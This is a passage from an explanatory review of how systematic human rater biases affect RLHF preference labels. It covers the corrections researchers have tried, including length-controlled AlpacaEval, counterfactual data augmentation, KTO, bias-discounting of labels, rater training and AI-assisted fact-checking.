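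A model that assumes one true answer for each item will also treat differences in values as mistakes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applies the basic model to DICES, a pair of datasets in which many people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. The model was more than 99% confident in a single label for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other, because it treated legitimate minority disagreement as incompetence. The paper claims only that the model's labels depart from the raw votes, not that the raw votes are correct.

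### Assuming a model of human error

If developers can't learn a model of human error from the labels, they have to make assumptions about it. Most research on such assumptions concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants from a series of their actions. The experiments use small artificial worlds and mostly simulated people, so researchers can check the inferred preferences against the real ones.

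#### Learning the biases

Suppose a student allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) points out. But modelling mistakes as random noise gives no reason to prefer this explanation to the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

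Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases with a neural network. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards and penalties on seven squares. Some of these simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to small rewards nearby, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Others planned perfectly, and every type also had a version that made random errors. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly using the inferred rewards.

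| How the program modelled the simulated people | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed they were perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed they were rational apart from random errors | 80% |
| Learned their biases, starting from near-rational planning | 86% |
| Learned their biases from tasks where it knew what they wanted | 90% |
| Learned their biases with neither kind of help | 3% |

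*Results from Shah and colleagues, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people.*

The bottom row shows the identifiability problem in practice. Without an outside assumption, the program learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted, even with 8,000 examples of their behaviour. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. For simulated people who planned perfectly, the learning methods collected about 87% of the reward, while an exact planning model collected 98%.

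The method also assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption and expect people to have different biases in different tasks. The evidence on whether biases transfer between tasks supports this concern.

#### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a bias can make it easier to infer what a person wants, if the program making the inference models the bias correctly. In one of their simulations, a driver who planned well ahead behaved much the same whether or not they liked to go fast. A shortsighted driver who liked speed left the road to overtake, which revealed the preference. Given four possible sets of preferences, the program assigned the true one a probability of about 50% for the most shortsighted driver and 25%, no better than guessing, for the most farsighted one. These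 percentages are converted from the average loss. Small random decision problems and a grid world gave similar results.

When the program treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour altogether. It often did better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. All the people were simulated, so these results don't show that anyone can identify the right type for a real person.

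In a single comparison, a rater's choice is stronger evidence than an unbiased rater's if it goes against a known bias, and weaker evidence if it goes with the bias. Suppose either of two responses could be better by one point. If an unbiased rater picks the shorter one, the odds that it is better are 2.7 to 1. If the rater is known to overrate the longer one by 1.5 points but still picks the shorter one, the odds rise to 5 to 1. If the same rater picks the longer one, the odds that it is better are only 1.5 to 1.

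#### Small errors in the model

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that in tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to fire an engine, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

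The encouraging result limits the average error in the inferred reward to a constant multiple of the error in the model:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation example where this fails, but their simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, behaved as the bound predicts. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to one trained to imitate these players, the inferred reward improved steadily.

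That test was fairly easy because the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the data and a correct model of the person identify the reward uniquely, so it does not show how a developer could find the correct model. In the length example, a mistake about γ leads directly to errors in the scores.

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far behaviour can differ from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit. They conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. This is consistent with the bound by Hong and colleagues, which holds only under extra conditions, but it makes those conditions important to check. Neither theorem was tested on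 people comparing chatbot answers.

### Information from outside the labels

Verified answers can help separate the effect of quality on raters' choices from the effect of overrating length. Suppose checkers find a set of pairs in which the two responses are equally good but one is 300 words longer. If raters choose the longer one 82% of the time, its advantage is 1.5 log-odds. Then γ is 0.5, and the short response should win the earlier pair. What counts as an error depends on what the checkers verified. If they verified only the facts, calling the remaining preference an error assumes that only accuracy matters. The developer also has to assume that raters overrate length by the same amount in pairs that nobody can verify.

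Expert review can cover questions without an answer key, such as how to explain a diagnosis to a frightened patient, but it relies on the expert's judgement to define quality. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the average bias from a small set of judgements by raters known to be unbiased, but someone has to decide who those raters are. Experts may overrate long answers too, and their review would then confirm the error.

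Repeated judgements help to separate random error from stable preference. Suppose 62 of 100 raters choose the longer of two responses and 38 choose the shorter, and a developer then asks them all to compare the same pair again. If most of the 38 choose the shorter response again, they probably prefer brevity. If about 62% of the 38 now choose the longer one, the original split was probably due to chance. This method assumes that a rater's stable choice is what they want, so it can't distinguish a preference from an error the rater repeats, such as missing the same false claim every time.

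Longer deliberation can reveal mistakes made in haste. If raters switch from the long response to the short one after an extra ten minutes and a chance to look things up, the developer might use the later vote. This assumes that people judge better when they have thought longer, as Irving and Askell's definition of the right answer does. The developer must also decide how long raters should deliberate, since they might change their minds again after an hour.

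Response times are easier to collect. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who picked which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The time a choice took contained information about how much closer one bar was, while the choice itself contained almost none. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Recording times could therefore help distinguish close calls from hidden differences. But judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, and a rater who overlooks a false claim may choose quickly.

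Each of these methods can lead a developer to overrule raters' choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) discusses what it means to recover a "true" preference that differs from the one a person expressed, and warns of paternalism when a language model makes that decision. If raters change their vote after someone points out the false claim, correcting the label gives them what they wanted. If they still prefer the longer response, a developer who reverses the label is applying a policy about accuracy, much like the reversal of Arena votes against refusals.

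## Methods that correct labels or reward models

Votes alone can't reveal an error that most raters share, so every correction needs an outside assumption. Researchers have assumed that length shouldn't affect the result, that people value answers much as they value winning and losing money, or that an AI judge can recognise a biased choice. All of these assumptions have led to methods that run on real models, but most of the tests involved no errors by human raters.

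### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction is to estimate how much length affects the verdicts and remove that effect. Its best-known use is in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by their answers to 805 instructions. An AI judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and a model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. AlpacaEval did not originally control for length, because people in the data its developers analysed had shown a similar preference for longer answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, AI developers could raise their models' rankings by making their answers longer.

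Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the judge prefers the tested model = M + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + I

M is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and I adjusts for the instruction's difficulty. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. φ (phi) is the strength of the length effect for that model. Once the regression has estimated these numbers, the correction sets ΔL to zero and recalculates the win rate.

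Suppose M is −0.4, φ is 1, I is 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76 and the total is 0.36, so the model wins 59% of the time. Without the length term, it would win 40% of the time.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to be as concise or as detailed as possible.

| Win rate | Asked to be concise | No extra request | Asked for detail |
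|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview, uncorrected | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 preview, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, uncorrected | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

*Selected results from Dubois and colleagues. The GPT-4 preview was also the baseline, so it wins half the time against itself.*

The correction removed most of the advantage that the GPT-4 preview gained from extra detail, but less of Claude 2.1's. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, the AI judge probably overrated length more than Arena's voters did. The comparison can't measure how much the voters overrate length, because it uses their votes as the standard. Dubois and colleagues accept that internet users may pay too much attention to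 surface features.

In 2024, Chatbot Arena's organisers published a similar adjustment for human votes, called style control. It adds length and formatting features, such as headings and lists, to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the language models. The adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and layout. This is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't imply that someone who voted for a well-organised answer made a mistake.

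#### Where the regression goes wrong

Dubois and colleagues also showed how to exploit their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the few that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, appropriately low, but a plain length correction raised it to 25.9%. Because the truncated answers were all short, the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at full length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

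As with raters' votes, the regression can't show whether longer answers win because they are padded or because they contain more useful detail. A developer would also have to re-estimate φ whenever training changed the answers.

The output is also a model's average win rate, which doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers could use their correction in RLHF, but they tested it only on AlpacaEval. They also describe reward models that predict length separately from quality, so that training can use the quality part alone. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that language models tended to be less biased towards length when the reward models used to train them were better at preferring a concise good answer to a wordy bad one.

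### Training on edited responses

A developer can also correct the reward model by training it on new pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., ICLR 2026) does this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

They first measured how much reward models and people disagree about each feature. For each feature, a language model took responses to 100 questions and rewrote each one to contain more of the feature, then rewrote that version to contain less. They compared the two rewrites with each other because the original response had not been rewritten and might have differed in other ways. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard.

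Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is how often a reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, which they compare with how often people do. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the human majority. A model can match people on skew and still have 100% miscalibration, for example if people and the model each choose the longer version in half of the pairs, but never in the same ones.

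Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the five features (−0.12 on average), while a reward model's preferences had a positive one (+0.36). The four reward models they tested disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon. Some of this may come from small imbalances in the training labels. When only one of two responses in the training data contained jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified such slight imbalances, so a large part of the problem arose during training, and correcting the raters' mistakes would not have removed it.

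#### Making the feature a poor guide

Counterfactual data augmentation corrects a reward model that treats a particular feature of responses as a sign of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither response has the feature. They used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, then paired this altered version with the chosen response, which was still labelled as better. The feature appears only in the losing response of each new pair, so the reward model learns to stop favouring it. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

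No one judged the new pairs, so their labels are correct only if the added feature doesn't make the rejected response better than the chosen one. That is safe to assume for padding, but turning a muddled set of instructions into a numbered list might well make it the better response.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
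| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

*Results from Bharadwaj and colleagues. A negative number means closer agreement with people.*

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between the reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. The correction made results worse for sycophancy and list formatting, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. Before the correction, the reward models had chosen sycophantic versions less often than people did, and lists about as often, so they had no excess preference for either to remove.

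The right correction also depends on the model. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. Training against sycophancy might therefore help an AI judge, even though it made the reward models slightly worse.

The average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. This is reassuring, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call the test a coarse measure of how useful a reward model is in practice. They also used only short, single-question exchanges in English.

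A more basic limit is that the method defines success as agreement with people. If most people overrate length, a perfectly calibrated reward model will overrate it too. The method can stop a reward model from exaggerating its raters' biases, but it can't correct an error that most raters make.

### Borrowing from prospect theory

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a particular relationship between quality and choice, which a developer could replace with one based on psychology. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, borrows from prospect theory. The method learns from individual responses marked as good or bad, for example with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trains the language model without a separate reward model.

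In prospect theory, people judge an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀, such as the money they already have:

value of a gain = (z − z₀)^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 and the loss multiplier of 2.25 are medians from experiments with gambles. The exponent means that each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The multiplier means that a loss counts for 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, a pattern called loss aversion. Gaining $100 therefore has a value of about 58, and losing $100 has a value of about −129.

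KTO applies the same idea to a response's probability. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began, so that a response whose probability has doubled has an r of 0.69. The reference point z₀ estimates how far training has moved the model overall. KTO then assigns these values:

value of a good response = w₁ × σ(c × (r − z₀))

value of a bad response = w₂ × σ(c × (z₀ − r))

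Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and c sets how quickly it levels off. (Ethayarajh and colleagues write c as β, but their β isn't the rationality parameter.) The weights w₁ and w₂ allow for loss aversion. Training adjusts the model to raise the total value, which makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely.

#### How much of the psychology remains

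KTO uses less of prospect theory than its name suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's value curve with the logistic function because the curve's exponent made training unstable. They left out the theory's account of how people distort probabilities, since people don't see the full range of responses a model could give. By default, they set the weights for good and bad responses to 1, which removes loss aversion. They generally recommend giving good responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion, though they suggest that bad responses may deserve more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic output.

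They tested several versions by training the same language model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of feedback generated by AI.

| Method | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO, equal weights | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| No reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Bad responses weighted twice as much as good ones | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| Good responses weighted twice as much as bad ones | 43.0% | 45.3% |
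| Logarithmic curve instead of the S-shape | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |

*Share of problems answered correctly, from Ethayarajh and colleagues. DPO, or direct preference optimization, is a common method that trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.*

Of the versions in the table, the one closest to human loss aversion, which weighted bad responses twice as much, did by far the worst on the reasoning problems. A version with a straight line instead of the curve did even worse, at 6.1%. The reference point and the S-shape helped. However, the feedback came from an AI and the tests had correct answers, so these results are weak evidence of how people judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

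The benefit of the S-shape also has a more ordinary explanation. An example affects training in proportion to the slope of the curve at that point. If someone marked a response as good but the model has made it much less likely, so that c × (r − z₀) is −4, the slope of the S-curve is only 0.018. The slope of the logarithmic curve there is 0.98, so the example has about 55 times as much effect. Examples that disagree this strongly with the model are often mislabelled, and they have almost no effect on training with KTO. This is useful when labels contain random errors, whatever the psychology behind them. However, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

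That drawback could be serious for systematic errors. If most raters approve of confident falsehoods, the model learns to produce them, and the labels from the few raters who object look like the anomalies. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters contradict one another about two responses, KTO with equal weights favours the majority's choice. In the pair that split 62 to 38, it would favour the long response even if length had misled the 62. KTO optimises for what people value, biases included, and doesn't estimate what they would value without those biases.

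#### What later results support

KTO is practical because ratings of single responses are easier to collect than comparisons. Later work mostly supports its usefulness as a training method but provides little evidence that prospect theory describes how raters judge responses. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes Binary Classifier Optimization, which learns from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by ordinary classification, with no reference to prospect theory. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies KTO to a small binary classifier and finds that it becomes a variant of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. *Step-KTO* (2025) uses the KTO formula to train models on maths, with labels that depend on whether the final answer is correct, so there is no rater whose loss aversion the formula could describe.

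*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) is the most direct attempt to add more psychology. In prospect theory, people overweight extreme outcomes. They might treat a 20% chance of winning $100 as if it were 30%, and a 60% chance of winning $50 as if it were 50%. Liu and colleagues argue that people similarly misjudge what a language model is likely to write, and that training should imitate this distortion.

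Their method regularly updates the reference model, an earlier copy used to measure how much the model has changed, and limits how much any one word or word fragment can affect training. With these changes, models trained on a fixed set of responses followed instructions about as well as models trained on fresh responses, which had previously won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often. Most of the benefit came from updating the reference model, a fairly ordinary engineering choice. The method also worked on maths problems, where the reward depended on correctness and format. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception might matter even there because the reasoning is in human language, but the result is equally consistent with the method simply making training more stable.

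Liu and colleagues also assume that people distort probabilities in the same way for text as for money, and acknowledge that this may not hold. To support the psychological explanation, researchers would need to measure how raters weigh good and bad responses, use those measurements to set the weights in advance, and show that these weights work better than others on new ratings.

### Discounting labels that look biased

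*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Horter, Markham and colleagues, comes closest to the original proposal to use known biases to correct labels. It gives every label its own rationality parameter β, and lowers β when an AI judge thinks the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the choice reflects a bias. θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply β falls as D rises. In the larger of their two experiments, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.40 and k = 30. With these settings, β is 0.95 for a label with a D of 0.3 and 0.05 for a label with a D of 0.5.

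The reward model trains on the usual loss with β included: −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))))). A label with β near zero has almost no effect on the scores. The method lowers the weight of suspicious labels but never reverses them.

#### The experiments

Horter and colleagues used two collections of multiple-choice questions that other researchers had designed to provoke cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, including anchoring and the conjunction fallacy, and CogBias has around 29,000 questions about 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct or least biased answer and an answer typical of the bias.

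Horter and colleagues simulated human raters' labels by recording three preferences for the biased answer to each question and one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a language model, which had to choose between the biased and correct answers to new questions.

| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.4% | about 41% |
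| Simulated labels, β fixed or random | about 1.8% | 9% to 10% |
| Simulated labels, β adjusted by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

*Share of correct answers, from Horter and colleagues.*

The setup almost guarantees the 1.8% figure. Three quarters of the labels for every question favour the biased answer, so a reward model that weights all labels equally will learn to prefer it. The gap between 1.8% and 67.6% is therefore less informative than the comparison with the untrained model, which shows a gain of 25 percentage points on CogBias and about 8 on BRU. The BRU gain is not statistically significant, with only 21 test questions. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. The training did not significantly change performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

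Applying the same rule to every question also makes the simulated labels much easier to correct than real ones. Exactly three of the four labels for each question were wrong, so a developer who knew this could have recovered every correct answer by reversing the majority. In real data, the majority is wrong on some pairs and right on others, and the developer doesn't know which.

#### The judge supplies most of the answer

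On BRU, the judge was a version of ChatGPT, which rated the biased answer as more biased than the correct one in 98% of cases. On CogBias, the judge was a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which did so in 82% of cases. The 82% was measured after Horter and colleagues had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge tended to rate the correct answer as more biased, and had reversed its scores for those types. They also chose θ and k to separate correct preferences from biased ones on a validation set.

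The benefit depended heavily on how well the judge could already recognise the error. For the 21 biases on which the judge's accuracy was above 85%, the trained model answered correctly over 80 percentage points more often than the model trained with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge's accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point.

A developer with such a judge could use it to choose the better answer and ignore the raters. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a model trained on the judge's choices. With equal numbers of correct and biased labels, their model answered 82.7% of CogBias questions correctly. This is close to the judge's 82% accuracy on validation questions, and roughly what one would expect if the judge alone had decided nearly every question.

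The questions also suited the judge because they came from well-known psychology experiments. In the Linda problem, the judge only has to recognise a famous fallacy, but to detect that a rater has overlooked a false claim in a long medical answer, it has to identify the claim as false.

Horter and colleagues tested whether the training carries over to another dataset. A model trained on BRU correctly answered 44.3% of a sample of CogBias questions about anchoring, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. The improvement is statistically significant, but both scores are below the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two options. The result also concerns a language model's own susceptibility to anchoring, so it doesn't show that a correction for human raters would transfer.

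#### How far discounting can go

The simulated labels make it possible to calculate when discounting works. Suppose one label favours the better of two responses and three favour the worse one. Let d be the better response's lead in score. The total loss is

−ln σ(β₁ × d) − 3 × ln σ(−β₂ × d)

where β₁ belongs to the label for the better response and β₂ to each of the other three. When the two scores are equal, so that d is zero, the first label pushes d upwards with a force of β₁ / 2 and the other three push it downwards with a combined force of 3 × β₂ / 2. The loss has a single minimum, so the better response ends up ahead only if β₁ is more than three times β₂.

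| β₁ (one label for the better response) | β₂ (three labels for the worse response) | Fitted lead of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

*Fitting one pair of responses on its own. A negative lead means that the worse response has the higher score.*

In the second row, the judge correctly gives the better label more than twice as much weight as the others, but the reward model still ranks the responses in the wrong order. The ratio of β values needed to correct the ranking depends on how lopsided the votes are. With five wrong labels for each correct one, β₁ has to be more than five times β₂. If the short response in the pair that split 62 to 38 is really better, the labels favouring it need a β at least 1.6 times as high as the others.

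This explains why no fixed β helped, since a fixed β makes β₁ and β₂ equal. It also explains why the judge has to assess the particular choice. In one test on BRU, Horter and colleagues set β only by how likely the question was to provoke a bias. Accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β, because all the labels for a question received the same discount.

The formula for β passes the threshold because it is very steep. If the judge gives the better answer a D of 0.48 and the worse one 0.52, the β values are 0.083 and 0.027. Their ratio is 3.1, so a single label outweighs three opposing ones even though the D values are nearly equal. A less steep formula would give the raters more influence but overturn fewer of their shared mistakes.

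Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy dropped from 83% to 57%. The average difference in β remained larger when the judge was right than when it was wrong, and they conclude that the method tolerates noise fairly well. But they recalculated β without training new models, and when the correct label has to outweigh three others, the difference must be large enough as well as in the right direction.

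If every label for a pair favours the worse response, a reward model fitted to that pair alone will score the worse response higher for any positive β, however small. At β = 0 the labels have no effect, and the ranking depends on what the model has learned from other pairs. The simulation avoided this problem by including one correct label for every question. In a large preference dataset, many pairs have only one label, so when that label is wrong there is no correct one to give more weight to.

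A negative β could rank the better response higher, but it amounts to reversing the label, which requires more confidence in the judge than discounting does. If the judge wrongly flags a correct label, reversing it adds an error to the training data, whereas discounting it only loses the information in that label.

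## Changing the judging task, or tolerating some errors

Instead of correcting labels afterwards, a developer can try to collect better ones by training raters, rewording the question or giving raters help from an AI system. The developer can also accept that some judgements will be wrong and design a procedure that still reaches the right result. Unlike discounting suspicious labels, neither approach requires anyone to identify which labels are biased.

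### Training people to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit an algorithm's assumption about how people choose. Researchers usually try to make the assumption more realistic instead.

In one study, participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple computer game. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. The researchers knew what participants were supposed to want because they had taught them the rules. Some algorithms assume that people compare clips by partial return, the points earned during each clip. Others assume that people compare them by regret, which is how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible ones.

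Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal and each clip lasts three moves. In clip A it heads straight for the goal and scores −3. In clip B it goes the wrong way but picks up a coin, so it scores −2 and ends up 13 moves from the goal. Clip B is 1 point better by partial return. But the best possible final total is 40 after clip A and 35 after clip B, so clip A is 5 points better by regret.

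| What the researchers changed | People per group | Fit with partial return | Fit with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
| Taught them in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | No real change |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly better (p < 0.05) | No significant change |

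*Results from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, compared with control groups.*

The rewording simply replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a follow-up with some random events in the game, a question meant to encourage a third way of comparing clips had no significant effect in that direction, but it did move choices towards regret. The tests count individual choices, and each person made dozens, so the results from groups of 9 or 10 people are less certain than the p-values suggest.

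Training had mixed success when people moved to a different game. Regret is harder to calculate, and the researchers suspect that learning it and then learning a new game tired people. The control group's choices also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

#### Better judgement or just conformity

Someone who learns to follow partial return will prefer clip B, in which the vehicle drives away from the goal. Their choices then fit the algorithm's assumption better but are a worse guide to how to play. When people were trained in partial return in the same game, the reward function learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to an identifiability problem. But training people in regret led to better reward functions.

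The difference between partial return and regret mostly disappears when people compare single chatbot answers, because there are no later moves to consider. But conformity to a preference model can be just as misleading there, since a rater who always picks the longer response also fits the Bradley–Terry model. To show that training improves judgement, a developer would still have to test raters on pairs with known answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could run a similar check because they set the game's rewards.

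### What raters believe about the AI system

Raters may also choose differently depending on how capable they think the AI system is. For example, a rater who thinks a self-driving car won't make mistakes may prefer a fast route along a cliff to a slow one inland, but following that preference is dangerous if the car does make mistakes.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect choices. One group watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be risky if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

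People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta here is the probability that a random person from the crash group is more cautious than a random person from the safe-drive group, minus the probability of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

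The analysis includes only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers for which they reported extremely high confidence. Most of the others failed attention or quality checks. These checks came after the videos, so the filtering may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

The result shows that a short video can influence choices, but not that it can improve them. Whether choices improve depends on whether the video gives an accurate impression of the car. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the current model does, and they call it manipulation to hide the model's failures to obtain particular labels.

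Raters with accurate beliefs about an agent may not always give the best labels. In a simulation with artificial raters, the agent made some of its moves at random. When half of its moves were random, raters who knew this produced an agent that scored −7.4 on average, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed perfect play. But when a tenth were random, raters who knew this produced an agent that scored 1.5, compared with 3.1 for those who assumed perfect play. Dandekar and colleagues say the most accurate beliefs generally gave the best results, which is true for three of the four levels of randomness they tested.

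### Help from an AI system

Raters who can't check a long answer by themselves might do better with an AI assistant. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of asking a person.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked raters to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

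The AI fact-checker was much less reliable when its answers varied between runs. It checked each sentence 50 times, and the share of runs that agreed served as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving only those sentences to human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then tested nine kinds of assistance, each with a separate group of about 72 people. Only one significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

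Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised their accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing them arguments both for and against the sentence's accuracy had no clear effect, whether the AI was right or wrong.

The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence. Some of the improvement over the 89.3% reached with unaided votes may have come from practice, because the unaided votes date from an earlier round and many raters belonged to the same pool. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combined system reached 90.3% with their votes. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. Assistance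 that helps beginners can therefore hinder raters who have learned the task.

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem on their safety-related questions. In one format, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and left the uncertain ones to the rater.

| Accuracy of committees of three | Without help | With help |
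|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet: questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task divided by Gemini: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Task divided by Gemini: questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

*Results from Shi and colleagues.*

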